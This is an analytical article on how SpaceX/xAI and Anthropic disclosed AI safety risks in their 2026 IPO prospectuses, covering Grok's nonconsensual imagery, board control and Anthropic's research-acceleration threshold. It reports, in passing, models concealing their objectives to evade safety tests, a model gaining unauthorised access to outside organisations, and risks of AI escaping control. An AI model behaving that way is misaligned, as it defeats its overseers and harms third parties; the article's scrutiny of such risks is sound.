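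All four cases involved claims about what an AI product could do or whether the company used AI at all. The authorities could check each claim against a plain fact, such as how many orders a person had handled. A statement that a company "rigorously tested" its models is easier to check than most safety language, but people could disagree about what counts as rigorous, and investigators would need the company's internal records. They would also have to show that the claim mattered to investors. That was easy at Presto, where automation was the product, and would be harder at Alphabet, which earns more than 70% of its revenue from online advertising.

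The penalties in the two advisers' cases were tiny compared with the $100 million Facebook paid in 2019 over its warning about user data. The payment settled SEC charges that Facebook had presented misuse of the data as hypothetical for more than two years after learning that it had happened. Facebook was a far larger company, so the amounts are not directly comparable. But the case suggests that the most expensive false statement an AI developer could make about safety in an annual report would be a warning that its models "could" cause a serious incident after it had privately learned of one.

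## SpaceX's prospectus and the safety record of xAI

Companies face stricter liability for an IPO prospectus than for later annual reports. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026 and published its IPO prospectus in a Form S-1 on 20 May. xAI had quietly given up its benefit corporation status two years earlier and rarely explained changes to its safety framework. The prospectus was unusual among documents about xAI because a false statement in it could cost SpaceX billions of dollars.

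### From confidential draft to sale

An S-1 usually starts as a confidential draft. Congress created this procedure in 2012, partly so that companies could avoid revealing sensitive information about an offering they might later delay or cancel, according to The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026). SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company replies with a revised one. The company must make the filing and its earlier drafts public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. It can then amend the filing until the SEC declares it effective and the sale goes ahead.

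SpaceX submitted the first draft of its prospectus on 30 March. The SEC's staff responded on 24 April with 56 comments, more than twice the average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings, according to *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026). The high count does not necessarily mean the draft was bad, since SpaceX combines rockets, satellites, AI and a social network. The Chinese retailer Alibaba drew 86 comments in 2014. After four rounds of comments, SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and raised $75 billion. The SEC released the comment letters on 13 July, so people who bought shares in the offering did not know what the staff had questioned.

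### Liability for the prospectus

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if an S-1 contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required, or one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

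Investors who sue over an annual report usually rely on the SEC's anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. They must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Omissions are also harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

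SpaceX sold its shares at $135, and they closed at $125.33 on 4 August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). An investor who bought in the offering and sold that day lost $9.67 a share. If the prospectus had concealed a material fact, the investor could claim that loss, minus any part that SpaceX proved had another cause. Claims across the whole offering could in theory reach about $5.4 billion, whereas California's maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework is $1 million per violation.

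SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also warns that the company's bylaws require arbitration for certain shareholder claims. Arbitration is normally private, so a dispute about what SpaceX knew might never produce the kind of public testimony that revealed OpenAI's delayed releases.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

Mike Swift, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, called the S-1 one of the most significant views into the legal issues of running a frontier AI platform (Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*). Most of what SpaceX wrote about Grok, xAI's chatbot, does concern laws and lawsuits.

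SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode present "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also said the modes could attract regulators and lawsuits, or lead some partners to limit distribution of its products.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok users posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and sometimes children on X, Musk's social network. One group of researchers estimated the number of these images at about 3 million, according to a Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). xAI said in January that it had added measures to block these requests, but Reuters found in February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even after users warned it that the subjects did not consent.

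In the prospectus, SpaceX disclosed that regulators and police in several countries were investigating the images. It named an Irish inquiry into whether xAI had complied with European privacy law, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how AI companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children. It also acknowledged lawsuits over the images, including proposed class actions, and said that regulators had previously shut it out of some markets. But in its warning about these investigations, SpaceX did not say how well xAI's new blocks were working, which would have helped investors judge whether the lawsuits would continue.

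SpaceX was more direct about misuse than Alphabet, which still writes that its AI "may" cause problems. SpaceX wrote that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" AI technologies such as its own for improper purposes, including cyberattacks. It also listed theft of its model weights as a risk, but as a loss of valuable intellectual property rather than a way for criminals to gain dangerous capabilities.

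### The missing safety framework

SpaceX named three AI laws in the prospectus: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It said these laws could raise its costs, delay new systems or force it to restrict Grok's "less constrained modes". It did not explain in that passage that SB 53 already required xAI to publish and follow a safety framework.

xAI did have a framework, and it had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. SpaceX mentioned neither in its warning about AI laws or its warning about harmful output. The nearest thing to a safety commitment in the two warnings is that SpaceX devotes "significant resources to develop, test, and maintain" its AI. Alphabet uses the same words in its annual report, so they probably reveal more about how lawyers draft these documents than about how xAI tests Grok.

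SpaceX wrote about rocket safety quite differently, describing "extensive safety protocols" to protect staff and the public and acknowledging that an accident could kill people. It also said that after several Starship test flights went wrong, the rocket could not fly again until the Federal Aviation Administration was satisfied about public safety. No US agency has similar power to halt the use of Grok, which may partly explain why investors learned so much less about how xAI decides whether a model is safe to release.

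SpaceX's lawyers probably also gave the images more space because the financial risk was greater. The images had already led to lawsuits and investigations that could end in large fines or the loss of some markets, whereas the penalty for breaking a promise in the framework is small.

xAI had made safety commitments and had not abandoned them, though someone who read only these warnings might conclude otherwise. No SEC rule requires a company to list its safety promises, and SpaceX, like Alphabet, states that the contents of its website are not part of the filing. The omission of a commitment from a prospectus is therefore weak evidence about whether the company made one, and somewhat better evidence that the company's lawyers did not expect it to matter to investors.

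### How the warning changed

The table follows SpaceX's warning about AI regulation from the first confidential draft to the first amendment. The entry for the public S-1 relies on MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

| Version | Date in 2026 | Wording about AI |
|---|---|---|
| First confidential draft | 30 March | Names the three AI laws; "we have received inquiries" about sexualised images; nothing about Spicy or Unhinged |
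| Second confidential draft | 7 May | Adds a paragraph on the two modes, and a warning that app stores could remove SpaceX's apps |
| Public S-1 | 20 May | Keeps the three laws and the risks of Spicy mode |
| Amendment No. 1 | 1 June | "we are subject to investigations and inquiries" about the images |

Reuters journalists saw a version of the prospectus in April. The passages they quoted, including the one about losing access to markets, match the March draft. The journalists did not report a warning about Spicy mode, and SpaceX had not yet written one in March.

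xAI had offered both modes since 2025, so the new paragraph reflected a change in what SpaceX disclosed, not in what it sold. SpaceX added it to the draft of 7 May, 13 days after the SEC's first letter. The timing fits a request from the staff, and McKenna and Usvyatsky confirm that the SEC's comments led to changes in the risk factors. But SpaceX's lawyers also had reasons to add the paragraph on their own. Journalists were still finding sexualised images made by Grok in April, and a specific warning would help protect the company in court. The dates alone do not show who proposed it.

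SpaceX later changed "received inquiries" to "subject to investigations", which made the description more accurate. The change probably didn't reflect a new event, because several governments had announced investigations months before. All the main changes to this warning made it more complete, the opposite of what Zhu found in most revisions of voluntary frameworks. SpaceX did remove one detail, a mention of the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of a law that could be costly.

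Comparing drafts also doesn't reveal everything the SEC asked about. Before the letters came out, McKenna and Usvyatsky tried to infer the SEC's concerns from the edits, and they were right in several areas, including the risk factors and shareholders' rights. But some of the staff's questions led to no edit. If the SEC asked about a safety problem and accepted SpaceX's explanation, the prospectus would look the same as if nobody had asked.

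Not every sentence was carefully checked, either. SpaceX had changed the title of one warning since the March draft, but in Amendment No. 1 the warning about harmful output still refers readers to it by the old title.

### What the critics wanted to know

Before SpaceX published the prospectus, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits sent prospective investors an open letter, the first of the Guidelight letters. They argued that investors "need more information to reasonably price" SpaceX's AI business, according to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*. The letters raised biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, which SpaceX's risk factors covered unevenly:

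- **Biological risks.** SpaceX's warning about misuse does not mention biological weapons. It refers only to "activities that threaten people's safety".
- **Cyber risks.** SpaceX acknowledged that people had used AI for cyberattacks, but did not describe how xAI tests for this ability or limits it.
- **Loss of control.** SpaceX used this phrase about rockets returning to Earth. It included "AI deception" in a list of risks but did not explain it.

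The first letter also questioned whether xAI was still developing frontier models, because SpaceX had agreed to rent much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If xAI was still developing them, the signatories wanted it to publish a safety and governance plan, WIRED reported. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to the magazine.

On the first question, the prospectus showed that xAI was still building frontier models, which strengthened the case for the plan the signatories wanted. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity that included about 325,000 Nvidia AI chips, but SpaceX was also training Grok-5 and said it had enough capacity for both. After the first three months, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

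The second complaint came from SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions. On 16 June, four days after the listing, it wrote to the SEC that SpaceX had failed to disclose the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. It also objected that the prospectus omitted Musk's March statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC thought SpaceX should have considered whether xAI's assets had lost value.

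SpaceX did tell investors that "continued turnover" might hurt morale as it expanded its AI business, and that hiring engineers for that business was especially difficult. But a reader could not tell from these warnings that most of xAI's founders had left. SOC's complaint about the departures is therefore fair, though it concerns xAI's value, not its safety. The departures would matter for safety if the people who left had been responsible for carrying out xAI's framework, which the letter, as reported, does not address.

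The accounting argument is weaker. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, and in such cases US accounting rules generally have the buyer record the assets at their old book value instead of the deal price. Much of the $250 billion probably never appeared on SpaceX's balance sheet, so SpaceX had less than that to write down.

The SEC declined to comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, so it could not have sued over the omission. The SEC had also let the sale proceed after Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked it to delay, although she objected mainly to the valuation and the advantages for insiders.

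Critics had more influence before the sale, when investors who wanted a safety plan could refuse to buy. Those who now own shares cannot outvote Musk, who holds most of the shares that carry ten votes each and can elect a majority of the board. SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas, where the law lets companies restrict many shareholder proposals.

### Since the listing

SpaceX published its first quarterly report, a Form 10-Q, on 4 August. AI accounted for $2.56 billion of its $7.81 billion in revenue that quarter, so SpaceX would find it hard to argue that a serious failure of Grok was immaterial. On the earnings call, the company referred listeners to the risks in both the new report and the final prospectus (StatementDog, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026), so the warnings written for the offering still applied in August.

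xAI had revised its framework on 30 June, the last day of that quarter, and removed its numerical limit on how often a model may lie in a test. SpaceX had to tell shareholders about this only if it was important to them as investors. Its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, will contain the next full set of risk factors.

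## Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments

Anthropic sold shares to the public five months after SpaceX. Nine days before trading began, it amended its prospectus to tell investors that it had reached one of the danger thresholds in its safety policy. It seems not to have announced this anywhere else.

Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published its Form S-1 on 26 October. It amended the filing on 2, 10 and 17 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would make the sale worth $58 billion to $64 billion.

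The law required Anthropic to release its earlier drafts before it pitched the shares to investors, so researchers can compare the June text with the October one, as they did for SpaceX. The SEC's comment letters take longer, but could appear from mid-December if the staff's review ended when the sale went ahead.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

Risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Alphabet's AI warning contains nothing comparable. The passages Nolan quotes from Anthropic's filing give no probability for such an outcome, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity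 at 10% to 25%.

The warnings about Anthropic's own use of its Claude models are more specific. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. Anthropic tells investors that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

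Anthropic also warns that misaligned behaviour could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". It had disclosed in the summer that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, so the "could" describes something that had arguably already happened. The Ninth Circuit objected to this kind of wording in the Alphabet case. But a lawsuit over this one word would probably fail, because Alphabet had allegedly hidden its problem while Anthropic's was public, and a court would read the sentence alongside the rest of the 94 pages.

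Some of the warnings are about what safety might cost the business. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. This disclosure is unusual because it gives investors an example of a restriction that Anthropic kept when doing so was expensive.

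The conflict between safety and profit extends beyond one customer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In its safety policy, Anthropic treats the same activity as a danger threshold.

Anthropic's large commitments to buy computing power would also make slowing down costly. The company left the total blank in October and filled it in a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figure as about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

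### Who controls the board

The prospectus describes five classes of shares, and the people who put up the money have little say in who runs the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
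| E | Employees, excluding the co-founders | Only certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

If the Trust's directors held back a profitable model, Class A investors who objected could not remove them, because normally only the Trust can do that. They also could not win any of the other seats without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. They could sell their shares or sue. Delaware requires $2 million in shares for a claim that directors neglected their duty to balance profit against the public benefit, which is about 27,000 shares at the middle of the price range.

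The founders are in a much stronger position because they can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders leave. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which matters because Anthropic presents it as a safeguard for the company's mission. It is hard to predict whether the employees would be a good check, since many joined for the mission but many presumably also own shares that would lose value in a long delay.

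The founders alone have enough votes to end Anthropic's public benefit status, unless its certificate requires more than Delaware's ordinary majority. They would still need approval from the board, and the Trust chooses most of its members. Anthropic filed the certificate with the SEC as an exhibit, so anyone can now check it without ordering a copy from Delaware.

The cover page's account of this barely changed between October and 17 November. Anthropic first wrote that it would create the employees' shares "upon the completion" of the offering, then changed this to "immediately prior to" it. Lawyers appear to have made the change to put the steps in the right order. The edits that matter for safety are in the risk factors.

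### The paragraph on accelerating research

Rijo explains that a first amendment usually either answers the SEC's comments or updates the accounts, and concludes that Anthropic's updated the accounts. But Anthropic also used it to add new language about its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the relevant paragraph through three versions. His newsletter credits a bot as co-author, so anyone relying on the quotations should check them against the originals on EDGAR.

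| Version | Can Anthropic spot an acceleration in time? | Has it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" one until afterwards | No warning that it is close |
| 2 November | Adds that it has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold; it has not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | As on 2 November | It has met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress; the sentence about current models is gone |

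In the middle column, the wording changes from "could" to "has", a change that careful readers of risk factors look for. In October Anthropic described a failure that might happen, and a week later it admitted that the failure had already happened at least once. Nothing suggests that it had missed another acceleration during that week, so the change probably corrected the disclosure rather than reporting a new event.

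The change in the last column is larger. Within eight days, Anthropic went from possibly being close to the threshold to having met it. Anthropic filed the second amendment on the first day it could lawfully start pitching the shares, 15 days after the public filing, so investors who read the latest version had the new text before they bought.

### What the threshold means

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, defines the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic can meet it in two ways, one of which is having models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said the model did not seem close to this.

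The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It takes as normal the higher of two baselines, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from extra staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

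Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, so "effective" scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. If progress runs at *r* times the normal rate, effective scale grows by a factor of 9^*r* a year.

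The policy distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote about compressing two years of progress from the 2018 to 2024 period into one. In April it conceded that readers could take this in either sense, and it described the new wording as a clarification.

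On 9 November, Anthropic announced that its newest model had probably not met the threshold, and the next day it told investors that the company had. The words "or expect" explain how it could say both, since the first statement was about one model and the second was a forecast. Relying on forecasts is sensible because much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards late.

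### What meeting it triggers

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists what the company plans to do at that point:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
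- test Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings
- make its own testers better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws
- publish risk reports on its progress, with a review by at least one independent party

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work, and the logs address that danger.

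The policy also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry at this threshold. It says a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team could not cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, and that the developer's controls would restrain even its own chief executive. Anthropic writes of these measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

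Anthropic makes two firmer commitments, but only for "highly capable" models, those that cross this same threshold. It commits to get an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and to delay development when it has a clear lead. The duty to delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently" develop, but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.

The November determination does not fit these rules well. Anthropic met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, so it can argue that no current model is highly capable and that the duty to get an outside review has not begun. The duty to delay might apply sooner, since it covers models that are only imminent. But that duty also requires the clear evidence about competitors. Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so by his account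 the condition is almost never met.

In the second amendment, Anthropic said that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. When investors learned that Anthropic had met the threshold, the company had not yet worked out what this required.

### What Anthropic had said elsewhere

Anthropic had given earlier hints. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

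Anthropic had been less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The nonprofit METR had read the private report and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate. In the policy's example, that rate would multiply effective scale by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

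METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which concluded from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic told investors much the same, though on the basis of expectations.

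On 2 November, investors received a disclosure closer to the private version of the August report than to the public one. The reason may simply be that Anthropic had three more months of data. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, because METR was about to publish and had already given Anthropic the chance to redact its text. If the prospectus had still contained only October's "may not identify" when METR's findings appeared, a buyer who later lost money could have asked what Anthropic knew. The SEC's letters may show whether its staff asked for the change.

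Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was for the August risk report. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic promised to publish more soon on the overall trend. A securities filing therefore appears to have been the first place where the public could learn that a leading AI developer had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

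Readers cannot check the determination. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, on which the determination depends. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

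Investors may also have welcomed the news. If the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, meeting the threshold is a sign that the plan is working. An admission that doesn't put investors off is weaker evidence of candour than one that might lower the share price.

### The six-week delay

Amodei uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" to mean slowing AI development to a safer speed. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic would take only one step towards this on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and that the other steps would have to apply across the industry. This matched an essay Amodei had published earlier that autumn.

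On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, and that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Alignment and weight protection are also the main subjects of the measures that Anthropic's policy sets out for its research threshold, although he does not connect the delay to those measures in that passage.

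The delay seems to contradict Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, but his sentence is a summary, not a quotation. The closest wording in the Responsible Scaling Policy is that Anthropic cannot *commit* to the industry-wide measures alone, which doesn't rule out taking them without a commitment. The policy also states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" where no commitment applies, and since April it has said explicitly that the company remains free to do so. Mowshowitz was right about what Anthropic had promised, but his summary would have been wrong within five weeks if read as a forecast of the company's behaviour.

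A filing can therefore understate what a company is willing to do for safety. Lawyers have good reasons to write it that way, because liability for a prospectus is strict. If Anthropic had told investors that it would slow down whenever its safeguards fell behind, and then hadn't, they might have had a claim. Omitting such a plan is legally safer and probably sells more shares. Mowshowitz voiced a similar suspicion in October, when he wrote that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

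But Anthropic has not restored the commitment to pause that it dropped in February. It chose the length of the delay and can choose differently next time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's voluntary actions "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time. He also writes, in a parenthesis, that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe AI could be built safely, "we would stop". That is firmer than the policy's "strongly consider", though Anthropic itself would judge whether it still believed this. Now that Anthropic is listed, investors could sue over a deliberately false statement in such an essay, but they would find it very hard to challenge a sincere statement of intention that the company later abandoned.

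Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had made the decision "recently". If that was before 19 November, people who bought shares in the offering might argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it. Anthropic could reply that a six-week delay is too short to matter to investors, but Amodei himself called it "very substantial" in so close a race. The SEC's list of events that companies must report within days does not include a change to a training schedule, but Anthropic's annual report for 2026, due by the end of March, may describe the delay.

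### Candid, or written for investors

Critics disagree about how honest the prospectus is as a whole. Those who call it candid usually point first to its length. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, and Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company trying to go public. Length is weak evidence of candor, though, because companies gain legal protection from every risk they list. Anthropic's specific admissions are better evidence, because few lawyers would volunteer them as boilerplate. It told investors that its models had learned to hide their objectives from some tests and that it had failed to notice its own research speeding up.

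Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks this is because Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. He is comparing the prospectus with what Amodei and his colleagues say elsewhere, and by that standard he has a point. An investor who read that AI "could pose" existential risks would not guess that the chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe as high as one in four. However, Mowshowitz was reviewing the October version, and both changes to the paragraph on acceleration came later and made it franker.

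Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus presents harms only as risks to Anthropic. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled in a project with Oxfam, and found that the prospectus mentions people relying too much on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else.

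Chakravorti is right about the prospectus, but the fault lies more with the law than with Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to tell investors what could happen to their money. Several of his examples also have little to do with Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged people by mistake. His better argument is about the periodic report that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must produce on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He says its disclosures so far describe effort and not results. Anthropic could put much of his proposed statement in that report, since the law already requires something similar there.

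Chakravorti also noticed a warning that plaintiffs could use Anthropic's comments on the dangers of AI against it in court. Anthropic has continued to make such comments so far, but the legal risk gives it a reason to be less frank. Later annual reports will show whether its warnings about AI become vaguer.

### OpenAI's confidential draft

OpenAI has also filed a draft prospectus with the SEC. Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Anthropic's S-1* that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had all done so by June. OpenAI has since ruled out a listing in 2026, and Parekh reports that people now expect one in 2027. The draft can stay confidential until shortly before an offering, and the public may never see it if OpenAI abandons the offering.

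If OpenAI goes ahead, its drafts will be unusually useful because the first one predates its disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Readers will be able to check whether that draft told the SEC that OpenAI's models "could" get out of its control, and how soon after the break-in OpenAI changed the wording. The prospectus should also show how OpenAI explains to investors that its charter forbids directors to consider their financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security, a rule Anthropic did not have.
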